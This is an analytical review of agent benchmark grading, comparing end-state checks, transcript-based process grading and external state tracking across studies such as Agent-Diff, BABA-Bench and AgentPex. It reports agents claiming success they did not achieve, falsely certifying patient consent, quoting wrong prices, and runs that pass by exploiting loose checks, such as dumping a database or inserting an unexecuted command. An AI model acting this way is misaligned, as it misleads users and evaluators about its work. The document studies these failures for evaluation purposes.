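Some masked errors go undetected because the final check is too loose. For instance, Dokme and colleagues found continued runs in AppWorld that passed the benchmark's tests with a duplicate payment still in place. Someone who favours end-state grading can fairly reply that the payment was visible in the end state and the benchmark's designers should have checked for it.

Agent-Diff checks the whole end state. Its 224 tasks use copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program saves every table before and after the run and lists all the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task comes with a list of expected changes. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one, so the list contains one deletion and one update. Any other change reduces the score for the whole task to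 zero. An agent that satisfies eight of ten requirements but also deletes an unrelated record therefore scores zero, whereas a scheme with partial credit would have given it 80%.

Pysklo and colleagues present Agent-Diff as an advance on τ-bench, which they say checks only the target state and not unrelated records. That seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' definition, which requires the entire final database to match, so any stray write should cause a failure. Agent-Diff's advantage may instead be practical. Its designers can specify the changes they expect and treat all others as errors, except in fields such as timestamps that differ between equally good runs.

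*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* turns such lessons into a checklist. It asks whether a positive result really means that the agent completed the task, which it calls outcome validity, and whether completing the task really requires the ability being tested. Of ten popular benchmarks that the team examined, seven had flaws of the first kind and seven of the second. For benchmarks that compare states, the checklist has three requirements:

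- The expected result should cover every state that a successful agent could reach.
- The check should include irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, so that it notices damage elsewhere.
- The state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach the right one through a trivial change.

τ-bench falls short on the last of these in the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Its check of the agent's messages is also weak in places. Because the program only searches for the required text, an agent that prints out the entire database would pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks.

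A check can also examine the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one of its attacks, the agent makes a database pause and times the delay. The original check searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The evaluator needs to know what the command did, not just that the agent sent it.

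The database comparison in *One Success Isn't Reliability* rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. Many of the failed runs ended cleanly after valid write actions, so a check for only those two signs would have passed them. In about one failure in ten, averaged over models, the agent's write went through but left the wrong result, such as a change to the wrong record. Agents sometimes reported these as successes. What the agent tells the user affects the verdict in only 30 of the 507 tasks. In the others, an agent that refunds the correct amount but tells the customer a different one still passes.

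*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives an example of an error that only the state reveals. An agent checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was acceptable and it had made the required calls in the required order, so it passed the checks on its reply and its actions. But the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points when it should have been 155, so the run failed the state check. Grading only the process can therefore miss an error, as it would have here.

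For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues analysed this way, grading only the agent's replies overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points, or about 60 of the 555 tasks. This is strong evidence against trusting what an agent says it has done. It is less clear how much of the gap an end-state check alone would close, because the strict score also requires certain actions, arguments and orderings, and a forbidden action fails the run even if the end state is correct. The action check accounts for 45 to 50 of the tasks removed from the success count, but the researchers applied it before the state check. An agent that never makes a required purchase would fail both checks, but its failure is counted under the action check.

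### What a perfect end-state check would miss

A pure end-state check, however strict, uses only the starting state, the final state and perhaps the agent's answers. Even Agent-Diff's comparison would pass the run in which both orders end up with Elm Street, because it would list only the two expected address changes. It would not show that order A had Oak Road as its address for two turns.

That was a transient wrong write, an incorrect change that a later one replaces or reverses. Defenders of end-state grading can answer that the environment was too small. If it had included the warehouse, the final state would have shown a parcel on its way to Oak Road, and the run would have failed. This is a good answer when the mistake has a consequence that designers can think to simulate. But when an agent changes a record and then restores it, the only remaining sign may be the time of the last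 modification, which Agent-Diff ignores because it varies between correct runs.

A larger environment does not help end-state grading detect a wrong belief that the agent never acts on. The agent's notes may give the wrong address for order A throughout a conversation that is only about order B, without affecting the final database.

The final state also doesn't show where a value came from. If a customer guesses Friday for the desk, an agent that repeats the guess gives the same answer as one that checked the schedule. In τ-bench, an agent gets the same credit for the required figure of 54.04 whether it read the figure from the order or guessed it.

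An evaluator can expose both kinds of error with new tasks. In one task, the customer could ask about order A at the end, and the agent with the wrong notes might fail. In another, the desk's delivery could move to Monday while she still says Friday, and the agent that copied her guess would fail. But even the small example with two addresses and four turns has eight places where a value could be wrong, and testing each would take up to eight variants of the conversation. The evaluator also has to suspect an error before writing a task that exposes it, whereas the transcript of the original run may already contain the evidence.

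## The case for grading the process

Yao and colleagues knew when they designed τ-bench that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earn full marks. People who favour grading the process think this is too lenient. In their view, a pass should mean that the agent correctly tracked which order it was changing, where the address came from and whether the customer had agreed. An agent that succeeds without tracking these details has been lucky, as the furniture agent was when the customer's last message overwrote its mistake, and the same error could make it fail the next task.

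An evaluator can grade the process by checking conditions that every acceptable route has to meet, such as looking up an order before quoting its price, rather than comparing each run with a single reference route. ToolSandbox, a benchmark that Apple researchers released in 2024, was an early example. It specifies milestones (events that must occur at some point in a run) and minefields (events that must not occur), and leaves the rest of the route to the agent. More recent methods also check whether the agent told the user the truth and whether it had grounds for what it did.

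### Judging the transcript

A log of tool calls can show that an agent called the right tool with the right arguments, but not whether it then told the customer the right price. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) proposes Procedure-Aware Evaluation to fill this gap. The method divides an agent's actions into reading (looking something up), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending the user a message). It also records what the agent had observed by the time it took each action: the policy and tool descriptions, the tools' outputs, and the conversation.

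Suppose a customer asks to move a flight to 7 March. The tool returns a fare of $200, and the policy sets a $50 change fee. If the agent quotes a fare of $150, its message conflicts with the tool's reply. If it changes the booking before the customer agrees, its action conflicts with the policy. If it charges the $50 and then tells the customer there was no fee, its message conflicts with its own action.

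Six conditions determine whether a successful run keeps its pass:

- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the rules, for example on which tickets it may cancel.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent tells the user about the rules is accurate.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent's claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other data it reports match the tools' replies.
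- **User intent adherence:** the agent respects the user's stated preferences and correctly interprets what the user tells it.
- **Question fulfillment:** the agent answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each condition scores 1 if it holds throughout the run and 0 if it fails at any turn. The gated score is

*U′* = *U* × *I*(pc) × *I*(pf) × *I*(ec) × *I*(df) × *I*(intent) × *I*(qf),

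where *U* is 1 if the run passes the benchmark's own check, and the six *I* terms are the conditions in the order above. One wrong price therefore turns a pass into a zero. A run with *U* = 1 and *U′* = 0 is a corrupt success.

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5, acting as judge, then read the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript, and identified the turn where each failure occurred.

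| Agent and domain | Success (%) | Gated success (%) | Successes that were corrupt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 |

In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower gated success rate. Gating also lowers GPT-5's retail pass^4 from 58% to 24%, and no other gated pass^4 is higher.

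Some of this drop comes from the formula, because adding a condition can lower the score but never raise it. If an agent met each of six independent conditions in 95% of its successful runs, about 26% of its successes would still be corrupt. A gated score therefore depends heavily on how many conditions the evaluator chooses, and two gated scores are comparable only if they use the same conditions.

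The researchers then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes. They confirmed 124 and rejected seven. The flags were usually right, but this review can't show how many violations the judge missed, because nobody reviewed the unflagged successes in the same way.

Several of the confirmed cases are masked state-tracking errors. In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member, but then transfers her to a human colleague and describes her as Gold in the summary. This is a provenance error, because the agent relied on the customer's claim when it should have relied on the airline's record. The run passed because the agent had made the lookup and left the database unchanged.

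One of Kimi's runs contains a binding error. A customer wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to New York's LaGuardia airport. He has five reservations, and the agent opens three of them, but never the right one. It picks a trip from Newark to Orlando, describes it as the Philadelphia one and transfers him to a human. The correct outcome was to cancel nothing, so this run passed too.

The review also found flaws in the benchmark. In another of GPT-5's runs, a simulated customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel or change. The agent refuses, finds her a new flight for $186 and asks her to confirm. She does, but her message also contains the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent can't make the booking. The run passes because the database hasn't changed. It would have failed if the agent had made the booking, which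 the policy allows.

This case shows all three flaws that Cao and colleagues describe. The task's designers overlooked a legitimate solution. The new booking would have met their written requirements, which were that the agent must not cancel or change the old ticket, but it would have failed the database check. The simulated customer also ended the conversation too early. The run still counts as corrupt because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer after she refused.

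The early endings also affect the results for Mistral. Cao and colleagues describe two runs in which the customer agrees to a change and the agent does nothing, and they suggest a systematic failure to carry out actions. But in both transcripts, the customer's "yes" and the end marker are in the same message, so Mistral, like GPT-5, had no chance to act. These runs are therefore poor evidence of such a failure, although both also contain invented or miscalculated prices.

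Procedure-Aware Evaluation uses the same six conditions for every agent, while AgentPex, a tool from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, derives its rules from each agent's own instructions. As Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe in *Willful Disobedience*, AgentPex uses a language model to extract explicit rules that can be checked against a transcript. It takes these from the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and tool descriptions. For τ²-bench's airline agent, it found 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also lists forbidden sequences of tool calls and the values that each tool accepts. It uses the customer's task to predict a plan and, where it has the starting data, a final state.

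Separate judge prompts then score the run from 0 to 100 against each set of rules. AgentPex combines the scores as

*S* = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

Critical scores, including those for the agent's messages and the predicted plan, have a weight of 3 in the average, and the other scores have a weight of 2 or 1. Because of the cap, an agent can't make up for a poor critical score by doing well elsewhere.

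In one example, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and passes τ²-bench's check, but AgentPex gives it a score of 85. The agent made subjective remarks, such as saying that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and four times it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, both of which its instructions forbid. It also didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

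The third complaint is weaker than the other two. Checking afterwards is sensible because a tool can fail silently, but the requirement to do so came from a language model's predicted plan. Marking an agent down for departing from that plan partly brings back grading against a reference route, which Anthropic and others warn against.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, earned a perfect τ²-bench reward in 58 runs. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them, or 83%. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of AgentPex's flagged verdicts on agents' messages by hand and found no false alarms.

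### Checking each step by program

An evaluator who controls the environment can check each action as the agent takes it, without needing a language model to judge the transcript afterwards. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) does this for patient advocacy, which involves helping a patient get care that a clinician has recommended. An advocate might have to find out which insurer pays for a new walker, obtain a prescription and order the walker from a supplier.

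The benchmark consists of 47 simulated cases, each built from a real case that expert advocates had reviewed. In a typical case, the agent writes to seven parties in ordinary language and has to discover facts that only they know. A language model matches each request to an action the party can take, and a conventional program then determines the result, updates the environment and grades the run.

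A run gets a strict pass if it meets four conditions. The agent must reach every required outcome, some of which have more than one acceptable form. It must have permission for each protected operation, such as the patient's consent before it sends her records to a clinic. Each fact it uses in an action, message or form must come from a source it has already confirmed, and must agree with that source. The agent must avoid everything the case prohibits, such as signing a false statement on a consent form.

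Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs but met the strict standard for passing in only 667. Among the 254 runs that made up the difference, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 contained an action or message without the required evidence, and 88 contained a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

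In one case, a patient wants a mobility scooter and allows the agent to contact his primary care office. Claude Opus 5 later books him an appointment at a wheelchair clinic. It gives the clinic his date of birth and member number, and writes that he has signed a consent covering the evaluation, although the only consent he signed was for the primary care office. It had also certified on the consent form that he had reviewed how to withdraw his permission, but it never asked him whether he had. Sixteen runs by various models reached every required outcome in this case, and all 16 made the same false certification.

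Agents did not generally break rules to save effort. Among the runs that reached the outcomes, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, while the others took 56. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the rule-breaking run was still six steps longer on average. This fits the idea that agents lose track of the task in long runs, although a longer run also has more opportunities for a violation.

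The share of outcome-complete runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in light cases to 24% in standard ones and 45% in hard ones. An end-state check would therefore be most misleading on the tasks where an owner most needs to know whether the agent is reliable. The rise does not show that agents become four times as careless, because the hard cases also contain more rules to break. On average, they involve nearly four permissions the agent lacks at the start, compared with fewer than one in the light cases.

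The strict grade also changes the rankings. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, reaching every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but it passed the strict grade in 52.5%. Grok 4.6 completed only 66.0% and had the same strict pass rate. Kimi K3 fell from fourth to joint seventh, and GLM-5.2 from sixth to ninth. With 47 cases, the benchmark can't reliably separate the top six models, so the exact places matter less than the gap between each model's two scores.

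An experiment with Muse Spark 1.2 gives better evidence that the two grades measure different things. When the researchers reduced its reasoning to the minimum, the share of runs that reached the outcomes fell from 52.5% to 44.0%, while the strict rate fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. Among the runs that reached the outcomes, 12 of 74 broke a rule at full reasoning, compared with 38 of 62 at minimal reasoning. Grading only the outcomes would have shown a modest decline and missed the much larger rise in rule violations.

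When Muse Spark had its full reasoning and a safe route in advance, its strict rate rose to 97.2%, so it could evidently follow the procedure once it knew the steps. Agents also broke rules that they had read. Within each model, 29% of runs that opened the guide to consent had a permission violation, compared with 39% of those that didn't. Agents chose whether to open the guide, so this comparison doesn't show how much it helped.

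BABA-Bench checks permission and evidence as the agent acts. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) concentrates on evidence, and checks whether the agent could validly have reached its answer from what it looked up. Flynt calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but rests on too little evidence or on evidence the agent should not have used. For example, a question might ask whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on 5 March that a client was likely to leave. If an earlier email had warned him, the right answer is yes. But an agent that answers yes because of a report dated 12 March has relied on something Morgan could not yet have seen.

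To set up the test, a program records the agent at work and drafts a contract from the recording. The contract specifies who can see which documents, which time period counts and where the agent has to search. After a person corrects the draft, the program can score later runs against it without a judge model, so the same run always receives the same score.

The questions fall into three groups. Perspective questions ask what someone could have known at a given time. Counterfactual questions ask whether one event caused another, and the agent has to find records that link the two. Silence questions ask whether something happened at all, and an agent that answers no must have searched the places where a record would be. The score is

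*S* = (*w*ₐ × answer score + *w*ₜ × evidence score) × (1 − *v*)²,

where the weights *w*ₐ and *w*ₜ add up to 1 and *v* is the rate of access and date violations in the agent's tool calls. The evidence score has a weight of 0.5 for Counterfactual questions, 0.6 for Perspective and 0.7 for Silence. If half the calls break a rule, the agent loses three quarters of its score.

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company. One asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The agent answered yes because she had attended a meeting with the same two people. But the discussion was in the company's meeting transcripts, which her role didn't allow her to open. The program counted seven access violations, one for each time the agent consulted material closed to her. Strangely, the reported final score of 0.230 is just the weighted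 evidence score (0.6 × 0.384), with no deduction for those violations.

Nearly all of GroundEval's checks concern where a fact came from and whether it was valid at the time, so most of the violations it finds would count as state errors. But Flynt's claim that the problem is "common rather than exceptional" goes beyond his evidence. He doesn't report how many right answers rested on invalid evidence, and in all three of his worked examples the agent's final answer was wrong, so an ordinary comparison with the correct answer would have caught the errors. GroundEval is therefore useful for finding masked errors, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

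### State errors and protocol breaches

The other three studies do report how many successful runs contain a violation, but a violation isn't necessarily a state-tracking error. One test is whether the agent would have avoided the violation if it had the right facts about the task. The agent that transferred the customer over the Orlando trip made a state-tracking error, because it would not have done so if it had known which reservation was the Philadelphia one. An agent that writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same message breaks a protocol, but it may have every fact right.

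The counts published for Procedure-Aware Evaluation allow a rough calculation. Each model attempted each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks four times, for a total of 200 runs per model, so the success rates correspond to 120, 96 and 80 successful runs.

| Airline runs | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 120 | 96 | 80 |
| Flagged as corrupt | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Reported wrong data | 2 | 8 | 27 |
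| Claims and actions at odds | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Misstated the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Broke the policy | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Ignored the user's wishes or a question | 4 | 1 | 6 |

A run can appear in several of the lower rows. Wrong data, the closest match to a state error, occurred in about 2% of GPT-5's successful runs, 8% of Kimi's and 34% of Mistral's, far below the rates of corrupt success. In one run, Mistral quoted a customer $69 for an upgrade and then charged him $209. The run passed because the final database, including the upgrade, matched the benchmark's expected result.

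The review found 178 errors across the three models. Wrong data accounts for 37 (21%) and conflicts between claims and actions for 22 (12%), so on a generous count about a third are state-tracking errors. At least four of the 22 conflicts involve the marker that ends the conversation, and the agent probably didn't cause those. Another 108 errors (61%) concern policy. Most of these aren't state-tracking errors, because the policy stays the same throughout the run. For example, an agent that invents a 48-hour free cancellation period has misreported a fixed document but may still be tracking the customer's ticket correctly.

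The division can err in both directions. Kimi told one customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm, but its reasoning contained the correct conversion, so it may have had the right time and written the wrong one. Some policy errors also start with a wrong fact. The mistake over the Orlando trip was one state error, but it counted as three violations, one under the agent's data and the others under respect for the customer's request and compliance with policy. The method also can't detect a wrong belief that never affects what the agent writes or does.

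In BABA-Bench, the evidence failures are the clearest candidates for state errors. They occurred in 126 of the 254 rule-breaking runs and in 14% of the 921 runs that reached every outcome. Most often, the agent acted before it had the evidence it needed, which is a provenance error.

Permission failures are harder to classify. An agent that never asks for consent has breached a protocol. But the agent that presented the patient's consent for his primary care office as consent for the wheelchair clinic may have made a binding error, by attaching a real permission to the wrong party. The count of 164 runs without a necessary permission doesn't separate the two. BABA-Bench also gives the agent an updated file of the facts it has found and their sources after every action, which mostly rules out errors from forgetting. An agent without such a file might make more of these errors.

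AgentPex's 83% is the weakest evidence about state tracking, because Sharma and colleagues don't break down the 48 runs by type of violation. The most frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It accounts for 449 of the 723 violations they report for Claude, across 128 of its 140 runs. If all 128 contain this violation, which is one reading of the figures, at most 12 runs lack it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must contain it. This violation alone would then put the rate at 79% or more.

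AgentPex has one check close to state tracking, which tests whether the values in each tool call come from the conversation. All three models scored between 98 and 99 out of 100. This suggests that the models rarely invented values, but it doesn't show that they put each value in the right place. When the furniture agent put Oak Road on order A, both the address and the order number came from the conversation, so the call could have passed.

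Some violations fall between the two groups. In 11 instances, Claude did a sum itself although its instructions required it to use a calculator tool. One sum was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct. This broke a procedural rule, but the rule exists to ensure that the figure comes from a reliable source, so the violation could also count as a provenance error. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might welcome the shortcut when the answer is right.

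Protocol breaches can still be serious, but some can do far more harm than others. o4-mini scored 80.6 on the rules about the order of steps and Claude scored 59.2, largely because o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call. But o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying who they were, which neither of the other two models did. The shop's owner would be wrong to choose o4-mini on the basis of its higher score.

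## The case for keeping state outside the model

To grade the process, an evaluator has to infer from a transcript which order the agent thought it was changing, or where it got an address. Some researchers would rather have ordinary software hold the task state, update it after each action and pass it to the model. An evaluator can then read the state at any turn, as in older dialogue systems that wrote out every slot. The agent may also make fewer errors, because it no longer has to reconstruct the task from a long conversation.

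### Losing track in a long conversation

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models on 100-turn conversations. Each message reported changes to a budget, a group of warehouses, a laboratory procedure or a project schedule, and asked a question about the result. For example, one message might say that warehouse B had received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many it now held. In one condition, the model received the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the latest message and a summary of the current state from a program that kept the correct totals.

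When given the full conversation, the three models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns, 25% to 31% in turns 6 to 20, and about 10% after turn 20. When given the summary, they answered 65% to 71% correctly after turn 20. The drop with the full conversation also occurred when the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't explain it. In those easier conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full conversation and 82% to 86% with the summary.

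GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the conversation, but when Şenol sampled several replies to the same message, their similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has the wrong total can give the same wrong answer every time, so the drop in accuracy would have been hard to notice without the correct answers.

The summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier answers and supplied the correct state, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes helped. In a separate test on short maths problems, Şenol removed only the model's own replies. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout's gain was smaller and could have been chance. These models are also fairly weak. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on even the hardest questions for the test to be informative, so the fall to 10% is weak evidence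 about the best current agents.

### When a value is no longer in view

Agents that run for a long time often drop or condense older parts of the conversation to fit the model's context, the text it can read at once. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they need a value that is no longer in the context. In one task, the agent receives a new four-digit number at every odd step and has to repeat an earlier one at every even step, but it can see only its last four results.

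Averaged over four models, the agent gave the correct number 11.3% of the time when that number was no longer visible to it. When the researchers put the number back, accuracy rose to 100%. When they added an unrelated number of the same length, accuracy fell to 0%, presumably because the agent used the number it was given.

The 11.3% probably came from models repeating a number that was still in their context. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute it to lucky guesses, but a blind guess at a four-digit number would be right about once in 10,000 times. The models' earlier answers also stayed in context, and one of these would sometimes have been the right number. If the models were repeating numbers, these correct answers were provenance errors that an endpoint check would pass.

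The damage from a missing value depends on how later steps use it. In a task where each sum fed into later sums, one run of 64 steps had 19 errors at steps with a missing number and 26 at steps that used those wrong results. The agent made no arithmetic mistakes. When the task was to find the larger of two earlier results, agents still got 64% of steps right, partly because the missing number often wasn't the larger one. When agents were allowed to rebuild a lost result by looking up the earlier results it was computed from, they succeeded in 69 of 88 attempts, with no wasted lookups, and stopped too early in the other 19.

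Mehrotra and colleagues also calculate how much an agent's record has to hold. They group together all histories that call for the same responses from this point on, whatever the user asks next. If there are *N* groups, the record has to distinguish between them, and its minimum size is

EIR = log₂ *N* bits,

where EIR stands for execution information requirement. The furniture shop's two orders, for example, had nine possible combinations of addresses. If the customer may ask for either address, all nine matter and the record needs about 3.2 bits. If she will only ask whether the addresses match, there are two groups and one bit is enough.

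A record with enough space can still lose results the agent needs. In the summing task, an agent needed access to its last 16 results. One agent that kept exactly those scored 93%. Another, which also had room for 16 but discarded the least recently used result, scored 41%. Its score rose to 93% when the researchers restored the discarded results.

Commercial and open-source memory systems varied just as widely. On the task of repeating earlier numbers, agents scored 99.6% with Mem0 and 37.0% with Letta. These scores depend partly on how each model used the system, so they aren't a general ranking of the products. Some memory systems also rewrite old facts, which can lose the correct value. Storing labelled values instead of free text helped more reliably, raising accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points for all four models.

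### Showing, instructing and enforcing

Even if the software has the correct state, its designers still have to decide how to use it. They could show it to the model, tell the model what to do next, or block actions that conflict with it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares these options using the same models and tasks.

The agent manages a purchasing project with steps such as requesting quotes, choosing a supplier and placing the order. Some steps require others to be finished first. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and changes some of the prerequisites. She also asks for two steps too early, mentions two finished steps again without asking for a repeat, and authorises one repeat. A run succeeds only if the agent carries out every due step exactly once, makes the authorised repeat and does nothing else.

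The software represents the project as a state machine, *G* = (*V*, *E*, *σ*, *α*). *V* is the set of steps and *E* records which steps depend on which others. *σ* gives each step a status: to do, blocked, done or cancelled. *α* contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly asked the agent to repeat.

The agent's own model builds this state machine from the user's written instructions, called the brief, and updates it when the user revises the plan. At each turn, a separate call to the model matches the user's request to a step. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the step's code and the current request's work-order number. This line is a receipt, and only a valid receipt changes the step's status to done. If the agent merely says it has chosen a supplier, the state stays the same.

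The researchers tested four conditions:

- **Transcript:** the agent sees only the brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** it also sees the correct status of every step at each turn.
- **Directive:** the software tells it what the state implies for the current request, for example that the step is already done.
- **Gate:** it receives the same directive, and the software also refuses any action on a step that is blocked, cancelled, or done without permission to repeat it.

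The table shows the percentage of successful runs, out of 128 in each case. The 15-step projects also have more prerequisites for their size.

| Model and project size | Transcript | Checklist | Directive | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38 | 55 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50 | 59 | 87 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 80 | 80 | 88 | 95 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 63 | 88 | 95 | 93 |
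| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25 | 32 | 68 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32 | 36 | 75 | 97 |

The checklist had an advantage over the directive and the gate because the researchers took it from the test's correct record rather than from the state machine the model had built. Even so, the checklist was not enough for either open-weight model when the model did not reason before each turn. For Qwen3.6-35B, the gain over the transcript was too small to rule out chance.

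In the follow-up test, where the user gives a new work order for a finished step, Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of its replies with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist and 1% with a directive. Erasing the model's own earlier receipt from the conversation raised the figure to 79%. With a status list they wrote themselves, agents succeeded in 70% and 79% of runs on the two project sizes, which was better than with the correct checklist. Nobody checked these lists, and the agents still repeated some finished steps, but writing the state down may have influenced them more than reading it.

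The test format exaggerates the smaller model's problem. In more than half of its repeat bookings in the follow-up test, the model wrote that the step was done and then wrote the booking line anyway. When each step was a tool call, it repeated a finished step only about 2% of the time. The checklist still gave no reliable benefit in the tool-call version, where the model's success rate went from 52% to 58% with the checklist and to 88% with directives.

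Stronger models may need less help tracking state. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B did much better from the transcript alone, and the gate no longer had a reliable advantage over directives. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model, succeeded in all 32 runs from the transcript when it could reason and the brief said each step should happen only once. Without that sentence, it succeeded in 16.

The gate's advantage also depends on the task. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but showing the model the state raised it to 52%, so blocking actions added little. The gate made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. PM-Bench tests whether an agent recognises when an action it has to take later becomes due. Qwen3-235B scored 77% on this benchmark when it saw the record and 70% to 72% with the gates. A gate that enforced the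 software's judgement of what was due lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%, because most of the actions it refused were due.

### Knowing the facts but not acting on them

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that a record of facts may not prevent. Its benchmark has 490 simulated conversations on everyday subjects such as travel, health and technical support. In one, a beginner wants an Excel spreadsheet to track stock. Over several turns, she also asks for barcode scanning, a link to her payment system, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting. She then asks for a timeline to build it all in a couple of months. A correct answer has to tell her that this is now a large software project and the timeline is unrealistic. The model in the example recognised how complex the project had become but gave her a schedule anyway.

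The nine models passed between 43% and 60% of the conversations overall. They passed 87% to 96% of those that mainly required tracking changing constraints and applying them to the right person or item. They averaged about 25% both on conversations like the spreadsheet one, where the request gradually grew beyond what was possible, and on those where the user moved on to practical details although a basic decision no longer made sense.

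Chen and colleagues then took conversations that a model consistently failed and put all the user's facts and her final question into a single prompt. Many of these now passed, so the models could handle many of the problems when they had everything at once. Most of the conversations that had consistently passed still did in this format. But the single prompt also removed the model's earlier replies, in which it might already have agreed to an unrealistic plan, so the improvement may not be due to better access to the facts.

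State aids during the conversation helped much less. On 200 of the conversations, prompts to track the state improved Qwen3.6-Plus by 3.6%, and visible summaries improved a model listed as OAI-5.5 by 7.3%. Asking the model to correct its own reply, which isn't a state aid, improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.7%. Although these individual models improved, none of the methods raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%. A summary can list the five new features a user has asked for, but the model still has to tell her that the plan won't work.

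### When the record is wrong

If software decides what an agent may do, the agent inherits the software's mistakes. In the purchasing project, when another model reworded the user's requests, the software still matched about 98% of them to the right step, but success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with the gate. Success did not change significantly with the transcript or the checklist.

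Most of the mismatches came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the software matched to a different equipment step. The software then reported the step to the agent as done or blocked, and the agent left out work that was still due. The model interpreted the same phrase correctly when it had only the transcript. Software that locks an agent onto one customer or order could similarly carry a wrong choice through the rest of a run.

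Errors in the stored state were just as damaging. When the researchers randomly corrupted the state, an average of 0.8 errors per run reduced success with the gate from 98% to 72%, and an average of 1.9 reduced it to 41%. A single step wrongly marked as done was enough to make a run fail.

A record can also match every receipt and still be wrong, because a receipt may confirm only that the software stored a value, not that the value was right. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) reports 1,074 runs in which an agent declared its task finished. In 393 of them (37%), the environment held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. A state machine that relied on such receipts would mark those steps as done.

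Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when a system cleans up the history of such an error without correcting the environment, as could happen when software condenses a long conversation or hands a task to another agent. They used tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, and saved 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every run with four versions of the history, always with the wrong value still in the environment. For each continuation, the researchers took the next two or three slots that still needed a correct value and scored the share that had one at the end.

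| History given to the next agent | Slots correct at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1 |
| Edited to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7 |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6 |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8 |

The truthful note added 15.2 percentage points relative to its control, while the false edit subtracted 6.4 points relative to its own. The two effects differ by 21.6 points, although both versions of the history contained the correct value.

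An agent that reads that a slot is finished has little reason to go back to it, but this explains at most part of the loss, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost were in other slots. The note and the false edit also differed in more than accuracy, since the note came as a message from the user and the false edit appeared as the agent's own action. Most of the note's benefit was in the slot whose answer it supplied. Still, the agent did worse with the false edit than with the history left alone, which is a good reason not to clean up a record before correcting the environment.

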